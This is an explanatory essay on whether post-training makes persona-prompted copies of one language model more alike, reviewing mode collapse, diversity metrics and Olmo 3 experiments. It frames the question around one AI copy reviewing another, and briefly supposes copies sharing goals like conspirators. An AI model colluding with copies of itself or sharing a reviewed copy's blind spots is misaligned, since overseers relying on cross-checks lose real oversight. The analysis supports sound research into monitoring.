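# Does post-training make copies of one language model more alike?

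## What are persona-prompted copies, and why might post-training make them alike?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies usually run many copies of a model at once. The copies share the same weights, which are the numbers set by training, but each has its own prompt and history. An operator who wants the copies to fill different roles, such as drafter and reviewer, puts a persona prompt before each copy's task. This prompt tells or shows the model who it is supposed to be. Post-training, the part of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may affect how much these copies differ from one another.

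The answer matters to any organisation that relies on one copy to check another. Suppose a drafter makes a serious error in 10% of documents and a reviewer misses 10% of the errors it reads. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the drafter's habits, 1% of documents go out with a serious error. If the reviewer misses exactly the errors the drafter tends to make, because both run on the same model, the review catches none of them and 10% go out wrong. A firm or government agency that runs on thousands of copies would face this problem wherever one role audits another. The question also matters, though less, to social scientists who now use persona-prompted models in place of survey respondents, because a panel of near-identical respondents is useless to them.

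### Pretraining and the mixture of authors

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens that came next get a higher probability. This produces a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a fully open family of models: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics and code, then a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger model in the family, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

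A base model only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show what later training has to change.

Hundreds of millions of people wrote the text that goes into pretraining, and this suggests a way of thinking about base models that much of the argument over copies relies on. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, describe a base model's response as carrying "a mixture of voices" from the authors behind the training text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a formula for human dialogue:

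$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is the next utterance, and $z$ is everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as beliefs, mood and goals. The formula describes picking a speaker from all those who could plausibly have produced the text so far, then picking something that speaker would write next. After two lines of small talk, the possible continuations vary widely because almost anyone could be speaking, but ten pages of autobiography leave a much narrower range of speakers.

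Strictly, the formula describes people, and it applies to a base model only to the extent that the training text is representative and the training has worked. Kang and colleagues tested this on seven pairs of base and chat models, each model with roughly 7 to 24 billion parameters. A model that has learned how people write should assign a real human reply about the same probability as its own samples. The base models came close to that, but their chat versions assigned far higher probability to their own outputs than to human replies. This is decent support for the mixture picture of what base models output, at least for English dialogue. It doesn't show whether the network represents speakers internally, a view that Kang and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Andreas.

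### What post-training does

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on examples of questions followed by good answers. According to Lambert, early recipes used around 10,000 examples and later open ones used around a million. After this stage, the model answers the question about France.

Preference training comes next and works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices and score any answer. The developer then scores new answers from the language model and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces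 the human judges with a language model, often one that compares the answers against written principles. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such tasks. A checking function replaces the reward model. The language model receives a fixed reward if its answer passes the check, for instance by matching the known solution to a mathematics problem, and no reward otherwise.

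Current recipes apply these methods in sequence, often over several rounds. Lambert describes several 2026 models whose developers first trained separate specialists (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then trained one final model to imitate them all. "Post-training" therefore covers a large and changing set of procedures, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Kang and colleagues offer a general account of what the bundle does to the mixture. Developers want an assistant that is predictable and keeps one voice. In the formula, the personality part of $z$ then stops depending on the context $c$, so the same assistant replies whatever text comes before. If that were literally true, a persona prompt could change a chat model's topic and goals but never its character. The claim is theoretical and covers only the direction of the change, so experiments have to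 measure its size.

### Sampling and temperature

A model outputs probabilities, and software has to turn them into text. It does so by sampling: it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw is. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

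At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at $T = 0.5$, and roughly 47%, 33% and 19% at $T = 2$. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so two copies with the same prompt produce the same text, barring small numerical differences in the hardware.

Two copies of one model can thus give different answers because of chance in sampling, or because their prompts and histories differ. Chance alone produces variation within a persona, meaning the spread of answers when the same persona gets the same question repeatedly. An operator who assigns roles is counting on variation between personas, meaning a change in the typical answer when the persona changes.

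### How to give a model a persona

A chat model takes its persona from an instruction. Most chat formats start with a slot for a system prompt, which the user does not normally see. The operator can use it to tell the model that it is a sceptical auditor or, in Lambert's example, a chatbot that talks like a pirate. Researchers who want many personas tend to fill in a template. For a study of word and colour associations, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, created 150 simulated people with prompts that began "You are a…" and continued with a randomly drawn race, gender, home town, age and occupation.

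A base model has not been trained specifically to follow instructions, so experimenters give it a document in which the person they want it to imitate is already speaking. Moon and colleagues generated life stories for this purpose by having a base model answer "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times. In one story, a narrator in their sixties recalls a backwoods childhood with a small bag of food for dinner and a mother who spent the grocery money on roses. The experimenter puts a survey question after the story, and the model continues as that narrator. Kang and colleagues gave a base model a Reddit thread that broke off just after a user's name, so that the natural continuation was that user's next comment. They gave chat models the same thread plus an instruction to simulate the user.

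That difference makes base and chat models hard to compare. If an experimenter prompts each in the way that suits it, both the training and the prompt differ, and either could explain the result. The amount of detail in the prompt also matters. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit a very large number of people, so a base model given only those traits may produce a devout farmer on one run and an atheist farmer on the next. They do not count this as an error, since both farmers fit the prompt. But some of what looks like variation within one persona is then variation between different people who fit the same prompt, and a long life story would remove much of it.

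### Where the worry began

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, brought the idea that post-training makes a model repeat itself to a wide audience. janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% probability on one next token. davinci's replies varied widely. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. janus called the pattern "mode collapse", a term from work on image generators.

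Raising the temperature did not remove the effect. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text still moved toward the same stock answer but soon turned into nonsense. janus also edited replies partway through and had the model continue them, and most returned to the same closing sentence. Some prompts did not produce the effect. When janus framed the request for random numbers as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 distributed its answers more evenly than davinci did.

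janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later added a correction at the top after learning from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays OpenAI's description of the training: text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks, and RLHF was not used until text-davinci-003. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model, and some cases in which RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, and some of those could have been RLHF models. The observations of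 collapse still stand, but their cause remained unsettled. They also concern a model with no persona prompt, which limits what can be learned from them about copies in different roles.

### From narrow outputs to similar copies

Many people who worry about organisations made of copies reason, more or less explicitly, as follows:

1. Post-training narrows a model's outputs.
2. The narrowing survives persona prompts.
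3. Copies of a base model, given the same personas, would not show this narrowing.
4. So persona-prompted copies of a chat model are more alike than copies of its base model would be.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 has the most evidence behind it, but the text-davinci-002 episode shows how easily people attribute narrowing to the wrong training stage, and a model whose developer skips or changes the responsible stage might not narrow. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 versions of Olmo 3, all from one base model, to find which stage is responsible. Some narrowing is also useful. If a model's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, replying "probably" every time is more helpful than replying "yes" four times and "no" the fifth.

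Premise 2 most needs separate evidence. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model that favours one view when the prompt specifies none from a model that cannot take up another view on request, and they note that neither condition implies the other. An assistant may suggest meat recipes by default but switch when it learns that the user is vegan. The narrowing could also persist within each persona yet leave the personas far apart. For example, a base model might support a tariff in 60% of its answers as a farmer and 40% as a banker, while the chat model supports it in 95% and 5%. Each of the chat model's personas would be more repetitive, but the gap between the two would have grown from 20 percentage points to 90. Anyone who measured only the repetition would wrongly conclude that the copies had become more alike.

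Premise 3 rests on the mixture picture. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gives it some direct support, reporting that base models given life stories express a wider range of tone, moral judgement and political leaning than post-trained ones. However, recent base models have seen more assistant-like data than the picture assumes. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining, before post-training begins, so the base model may already contain part of the assistant. Copies of a base model also have plenty in common because they have the same weights. Kang and colleagues found that both base and chat models have trouble setting aside what they know to play someone less informed. A drafter and a reviewer running on the same base model would share that weakness, whatever life stories the experimenter gave them.

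## What does it mean for copies to be alike, and how is it measured?

In the simplest sense, two copies are alike if they tend to give the same answer to the same question. How often they do depends on how consistently each persona answers and on how far apart the personas' usual answers are. Post-training can change both, and not always in the same direction. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates them:

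$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid P)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P])$$

Here $Y$ is an answer written as a number (for a yes/no question, 1 for yes and 0 for no) and $P$ is the persona, picked at random from those in use. The first term is within-persona variation. To estimate it, an experimenter asks each persona the same question many times, calculates the variance of that persona's answers, and averages these variances over the personas. The second term, between-persona variation, is the variance of the personas' average answers. The two terms add up to the variance of all the answers pooled.

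### A worked example

In the earlier example, the farmer supports a tariff in 60% of the base model's answers and 95% of the chat model's, while the banker supports it in 40% and 5%. If the two personas are equally common, within-persona variance falls from 0.24 to 0.0475 and between-persona variance rises from 0.01 to 0.2025, so total variance stays at 0.25. An experimenter who pooled the answers would see an even split from both models and conclude that post-training had changed nothing.

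Two copies that both play the farmer agree if both say yes or both say no. In the base model this happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and in the chat model with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. A copy playing the farmer and a copy playing the banker agree 48% of the time in the base model and 9.5% of the time in the chat model.

Now take a question on which the persona makes no difference, such as whether the government should publish trade figures every month. Suppose both personas say yes 60% of the time in the base model and 95% of the time in the chat model. Any two copies then agree 52% of the time before post-training and 90.5% after it, whether or not they share a persona.

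| Question and model | Yes as farmer / banker | Within-persona variance | Between-persona variance | Agreement, same persona | Agreement, different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff, base | 60% / 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 52% | 48% |
| Tariff, chat | 95% / 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Trade figures, base | 60% / 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Trade figures, chat | 95% / 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 90.5% | 90.5% |

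With two equally common personas and a yes/no question, the within-persona variance $W$ and the between-persona variance $B$ determine how often copies disagree. Copies with the same persona disagree with probability $2W$, and copies with different personas disagree with probability $2W + 4B$. Narrowing lowers $W$, which makes all copies agree more often if $B$ stays the same. If narrowing also raises $B$ enough, copies with different personas disagree more often. The same training could therefore make a drafter and a reviewer with different personas disagree about tariffs but accept each other's work on trade figures without objection.

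### The shared component

Neither variance depends on the overall average of the answers. Suppose a cautious reviewer rates a project's risk at 6 out of 10 on average and an optimistic one rates it at 4. If training lowers both averages by 3 points, to 3 and 1, without changing the spread of each reviewer's ratings, $W$ and $B$ do not change. The reviewers still differ by 2 points, but both now underrate the risk.

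Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, use a model of survey answers that gives this common part its own term. For one question, the answer of persona $i$ on its $r$-th attempt is

$$Y_{ir} = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all personas, $u_i$ is the stable difference of persona $i$ from that average, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is the variation from one attempt to the next. The variance of $u$ is the between-persona variation and the variance of $\varepsilon$ is the within-persona variation. A lean common to all personas sits in $\mu$, and nobody can detect it by comparing copies with one another. It takes an outside standard, such as the correct answer, the base model's average or the answers of real people.

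Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each based on one real respondent to the European Social Survey. They had two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 15 of the survey's attitude questions as those personas. GPT-5-mini's average answer differed from that of the matched people by half a human standard deviation, and Gemini's differed by 0.44. On 12 of the 15 questions, both models erred in the same direction. For example, their simulated respondents were more interested in politics and less religious than the real ones. The experiment didn't include base models, so it can't show how much of this bias arose during post-training.

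The shared component is harder to isolate on a yes/no question, because the variance must be small when the average is close to 0 or 1. In the trade-figures example, the drop in variation within each persona and the new lean towards yes are the same change.

### Measures of variety

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the options have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a model that splits evenly between two answers. If the share of yes answers rises from 60% to 95%, entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29. Entropy suits multiple-choice questions, but it ignores what the options mean. An even split between "agree" and "strongly agree" has the same entropy as an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". Entropy also depends on whose answers are included. On the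 tariff question, each persona's entropy falls, while the entropy of the pooled answers stays at exactly 1 bit.

Free text has no fixed list of options, and almost every output is unique. Researchers therefore use a separate network to turn each text into a sentence embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if the texts are unrelated. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 16 outputs per prompt and defines their distance as 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs. Different sets of outputs can have the same distance. It is 0.125 if 15 texts are identical and one is unrelated, and also if all 16 differ slightly, with a cosine of 0.875 for every pair.

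The Vendi score tells these two cases apart. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from ecologists, who count the effective number of species in a habitat. The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ texts, divided by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table add up to 1 and describe how the variety spreads over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

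$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score runs from 1, if all the texts are identical, to $n$, the number of texts, if all are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). A score of 3 means the set is as varied as three completely dissimilar texts. The set with one outlier scores 1.26, and the set of slightly different texts scores 1.97.

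How much weight the outlier deserves depends on the purpose. If one copy in twenty notices an error that the other nineteen miss, that copy may be the most valuable. But a 95/5 split between two unrelated answers has a Vendi score of only 1.22. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the score, the order $q$, that controls how much common items dominate, and recommends values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. At $q = 0.1$, the same split scores about 1.85. Flaws in the embeddings also affect all these scores. When the Vendi score and the average distance are computed from the same similarities, as in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

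None of this yet compares one persona with another. For multiple-choice questions, total variation distance does so directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. On the tariff question, the farmer and the banker are 0.2 apart in the base model and 0.9 apart in the chat model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to check simulated groups against real ones. It computes the distance between each pair of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, and tests whether the pairs that are far apart in a human survey are also far apart in the model. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts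 as much as a shift to "strongly disagree". The paper therefore also reports the Wasserstein distance when it compares a model's answers with human ones. This distance multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves.

Sampling error can be misleading here, especially in comparisons of base and chat models. If two personas both say yes exactly half the time, the measured distance between them will average about 0.06 by chance with 100 answers each. If both say yes 95% of the time, it will average about 0.02. Noise therefore inflates the apparent differences between a base model's personas, whose answers are closer to an even split, more than those between a chat model's.

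The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses between-persona variation as a share of the total:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B}{W + B}$$

On the tariff question, the share of variance due to stable differences is 0.04 in the base model and 0.81 in the chat model. Suchecki and Florès estimated this share for GPT-5-mini by asking 1,000 of their personas the same 15 questions three times, each time in a new conversation. The average was 0.825, so stable differences between personas made up 82.5% of the variance and changes between attempts made up the rest.

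Because the ICC is a ratio, it can make answers look unstable when they vary little overall, so readers also need the two variances behind it. The question about interest in politics had the lowest ICC of the 15, at 0.645, even though two attempts by the same persona matched 92.1% of the time, the highest rate of exact agreement. GPT-5-mini had chosen "Quite interested" for 88.6% of all personas. The total variance was about an eighth of the human figure, and a few personas that changed their answers between attempts accounted for a large part of it.

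A higher ICC isn't always better either. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, groups its simulated people by age and gender and computes how much of the variance in their answers lies between the groups. The share was higher when prompts gave only demographic traits than when they contained a real individual's survey answers. With survey answers in the prompt, simulated people of the same age and gender differed more from one another, as real people do.

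The last measure compares variation within an individual with variation across a population. Murthy and colleagues use it for word and colour associations. Each simulated person picks a colour for a word twice. The distance between the two picks is the internal variation, and the average distance between the picks of different people is the population variation. If the two are equal, the population is homogeneous, meaning a second person adds no more variety than a second pick by the first. If internal variation is clearly smaller, as it is among humans, individuals have their own associations. Because the measure averages the gap between the two, two picks per person are enough. Like the ICC, it cannot detect a tendency that everyone shares.

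### Noise and individuality

Suppose ten reviewers vote on a document, and six accept it and four reject it. They could be six lenient people and four strict ones, or ten copies of a single reviewer who accepts this document with a probability of 60%. A second vote on the same document can distinguish the two panels. The lenient people accept it again and the strict ones reject it again, while nearly half of the copies switch their votes. Only the first panel has a strict member whom an organisation could assign to risky cases.

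MiniMax-M2-Her, a real model built for role-play, came close to the second panel. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had it and seven other chat models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas. Its texts were the most complex, but only 17% of the variation in their linguistic features came from differences between personas. The other 83% was between texts written for the same persona.

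Raising the temperature makes repeated attempts vary more, but this would not replace the differences between real people who fit the same profile. In the experiment by Suchecki and Florès, the variation between repeated attempts was only 12% as large as those human differences. Even if it were as large, it would not last from one attempt to the next.

People's behaviour varies partly in response to context. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored people's posts on 26 psychological dimensions and found that only 26–28% of the variance was between people. The rest was within each person and followed the context of the post in ways that earlier research would predict. But when a model gets an identical prompt three times, a change of context can't explain differences between its answers.

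Stable answers can also mislead, because a model may react consistently to words that should be irrelevant. The ICC would count that reaction as a difference between personas. Murthy and colleagues found that putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question raised their measure of diversity more than personas did. An experimenter can guard against this by rewording the persona without changing its content and checking that the answer stays the same.

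Noise can be useful because a majority vote over varied answers can cancel out random slips. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a majority vote over 16 answers to school mathematics problems improved the base model's accuracy by 24%. The same vote improved a chat model trained to reason step by step by only 0.4%, partly because its single answers were already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. The most common answer was often the misconception, and more votes made it more likely to win.

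### Style, opinion, error and goal

Copies can be alike in style, opinions, errors or goals, and evidence that they are alike in one is weak evidence that they are alike in the others.

Even simple measurements can show copies becoming more varied in style but more alike in content. On a story-writing task in the Olmo 3 experiments, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the step-by-step reasoning model, while the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning model's stories were more similar despite their more varied wording, so a study that measured only wording would have found a gain in diversity.

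Similar texts can also contain opposite opinions. To detect this, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the outputs imply one another, near 1 if they are neutral and above 1 if contradictions prevail. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the reasoning model's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its score stayed above 1, so it was still making conflicting claims in texts that the embeddings placed close together. The score doesn't show whether the model held several viewpoints or was merely inconsistent. Such measures also don't show which viewpoints have disappeared, and a model could lose a minority view altogether while its outputs stayed as varied as before.

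When one copy drafts and another reviews, errors matter most. Similarity can be a good sign, since correct answers to a mathematics problem should resemble one another. The same experiments measured diversity over all 16 outputs and again over only the correct ones, to distinguish correct answers becoming more alike from wrong answers becoming less common. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the lost diversity came from correct programs becoming more alike, and the rest came from having fewer wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% came from correct answers becoming more alike.

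The variety of the copies' text does not show whether they fail on the same items, so an experimenter has to record which items each copy gets wrong. Suppose two copies each err on 10% of documents, and their random draws are independent. If every document is equally hard for them, both err on 1% of documents. If half of the documents never cause an error, and each copy has a 20% chance of error on each of the rest, both err on 2%. In general, if the two copies have the same chance of error on any given document, the rate at which both err is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of that chance across documents.

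Of the kinds of likeness, shared goals are the furthest from what these measures capture. Copies can write in the same style and make the same mistakes while pursuing different goals, as two barristers from the same chambers may when one prosecutes a defendant and the other defends him. Copies with very different personas can also share a goal, just as conspirators may have only their plan in common. Evidence about goals has to come from what copies do when their assigned roles conflict or when they have a chance to help one another.

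## How much does post-training narrow a model's writing and opinions?

The argument that post-training makes copies of a model more alike depends on the premise that a chat model writes less variedly than its base model. Personas complicate every measurement of variety, so it helps to test this premise with prompts that don't assign one.

### Answers to one prompt and answers to many

In an early study, *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues distinguished per-input diversity, the variety among many answers to the same prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety among single answers to different prompts. RLHF reduced both, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes in its review of earlier work. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show how much variety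 the fine-tuning had already removed.

Per-input and across-input diversity can change separately. A model that gives one fixed answer to each question has no per-input diversity, yet its answers on volcanoes and on divorce law have almost nothing in common. Across-input diversity falls when a model brings the same things to every subject, such as a closing caveat or a cheerful tone. This is closer to the question about copies, because a drafter and a reviewer never receive identical prompts. They are alike because of whatever the model carries over from one prompt to the next. Most of the later evidence concerns per-input diversity, so it bears more on how repetitive one copy is than on how much two copies in different roles have in common.

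### What each stage of training removes

In its Olmo 3 experiments, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows one base model of 7 billion parameters through three courses of post-training. The Think line trains the model to reason step by step before it answers, while the Instruct line trains it to answer directly. The third line skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards. Including the base model and the intermediate stages, there are 13 checkpoints, or saved sets of weights. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts.

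The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's figure.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score of a set of 16 answers, averaged over the tasks, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. So the answers from 16 copies of either finished chat model, given the same bare prompt, have less variety than two completely dissimilar texts. If anything, these figures slightly understate the loss, because running the base model at 0.6 instead of its recommended temperature of 1.0 lowered its embedding distance by about 11%.

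Instruct's −38 reflects a partial recovery of variety, because its fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62 points, not from the base model. The recovery probably came from the data, since Think learned from worked answers by only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from several sources. But the two lines also had different starting points, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the data.

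The table shows that preference training does not always cause most of the narrowing. In the Think line, fine-tuning removed 62 points and DPO removed 4. A model can narrow sharply without RLHF, as text-davinci-002 also did.

The 93% for reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence that this training preserves variety, because in most cases it had barely changed the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these versions solved between 50% and 61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One version is an exception. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of the HumanEval programming tasks at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model, and its outputs stayed at least as varied. So a model can gain a lot of ability without losing much variety, at least on one task.

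### Stories, summaries and contested questions

The results differ a lot between tasks, which the averages don't show. The last three columns of the next table give the share of the base model's embedding distance that each finished model retained.

| Task | Base model's distance | Think | Instruct | Reinforcement learning alone (mathematics rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 56% | 44% | 91% |
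| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 37% | 37% | 101% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 30% | 45% | 90% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 28% | 23% | 102% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 22% | 22% | 96% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 20% | 18% | 97% |

Readers want variety most in stories, which is also where the base model's output varied most. Its 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, while both chat models scored 2.6. Yet a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the chat models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories in only about half of comparisons.

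*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Think loses the most diversity on value-laden prompts, but its figures show a slightly larger loss on news summaries than on the contested topics in PRISM. Summarising a news story in a sentence hardly calls for many viewpoints, so a steep fall on PRISM doesn't by itself show that post-training narrows opinions in particular.

The contradiction classifier better shows how the views in those answers changed. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Instruct 0.95 and Think 1.04, where a score above 1 means that contradictions prevail. Instruct's answers became more consistent in what they claim as well as in how they read, but the change is small. A model would produce this pattern if it gave the same even-handed overview every time or if it took the same side every time, and the difference matters to an organisation that wants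 a dissenting reviewer.

### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

Much of the base model's variety may have been bad writing. Base models wander off the subject or stop partway through, and embedding-based measures count both as diversity. Chat-model stories won 97% of comparisons with base-model stories, so it is unclear how many of the 6.9 effective stories were worth reading.

The Olmo 3 experiments can test this on tasks with checkable answers. On the mathematics tasks, 57% to 64% of the lost variety came from correct answers becoming more alike rather than from fewer errors. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share was 38%. Together with the under-10% for HumanEval and the 83% for precise instructions, these figures support a position between the two camps that varies by task.

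The HumanEval figure is less reliable than it looks because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23, at least once in 16 attempts. Any estimate of how varied its correct programs are depends on those few problems, which were presumably the easy ones. The MBPP comparison is more reliable because the base model solved more than half of those problems at least once. On MBPP, a measure of how much correct programs differ in structure, rather than in text, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, so Think's correct solutions used fewer different approaches to a problem.

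Another test checks whether any of the 16 answers is right. If post-training removes only errors, a chat model should do at least as well as its base model. This held on most of the checkable tasks, but on TruthfulQA post-training also removed some correct answers. The base model gave at least one correct answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct, although all three were right only 8% to 10% of the time on the first attempt.

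One of the paper's own results also supports the critic. Its table shows that variety recovered on summaries when the Think models had to answer without reasoning first, although the paper reports no recovery on any task. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the finished Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On a set of newspaper articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse, with their win rate against human-written summaries falling from 38% to 12.5% on the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on the newspaper articles.

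Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, find that preference-trained models have more diversity among their high-quality outputs than models without that training. This is compatible with the finding that correct answers grow more alike. For example, a base model might write 16 drafts, of which 4 are good, each with a different idea, while a chat model writes 16 good drafts that share 6 ideas among them. The chat model offers more good ideas, even though two of its good drafts, picked at random, are more likely to share an idea.

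Which of these measures matters depends on the use. A novelist who reads all the drafts and keeps the best cares about the total. An organisation that uses one copy to write a draft and another to check it has only one pair of outputs, so it cares how similar those two are. On this second measure, post-training makes correct answers more alike, by an amount that ranges from slight to large.

### Larger and newer models

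The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is small by current standards, and one family of models might be unusual. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions at four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels. This measures content separately from style, which embeddings mix together. If every story is set in a forest, for example, the entropy for location is zero even if the prose varies.

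The tuned models told less varied stories than their base models at every size. The gap grew with size because larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models told less varied ones. Springer and colleagues credit NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, with finding this pattern first. Asking for several different stories in one conversation helped but did not close the gap. The experiment doesn't filter for quality, so some of the base models' extra variety may again be poor writing. But poor writing alone is unlikely to explain the trend, because larger base models write better and were still more varied.

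According to Springer and colleagues' summary, *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) similarly reports that aligned models can become less random and less creative than their base models.

### Likeness across model families

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a firm that finds its copies too alike would gain much by buying its reviewer from another company. The researchers selected 100 requests from a collection of real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as those for slogans, stories or product descriptions. They report in detail on 25 models, each answering every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

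Each model's answers tended to be similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the sets of 50 answers. Different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from different companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

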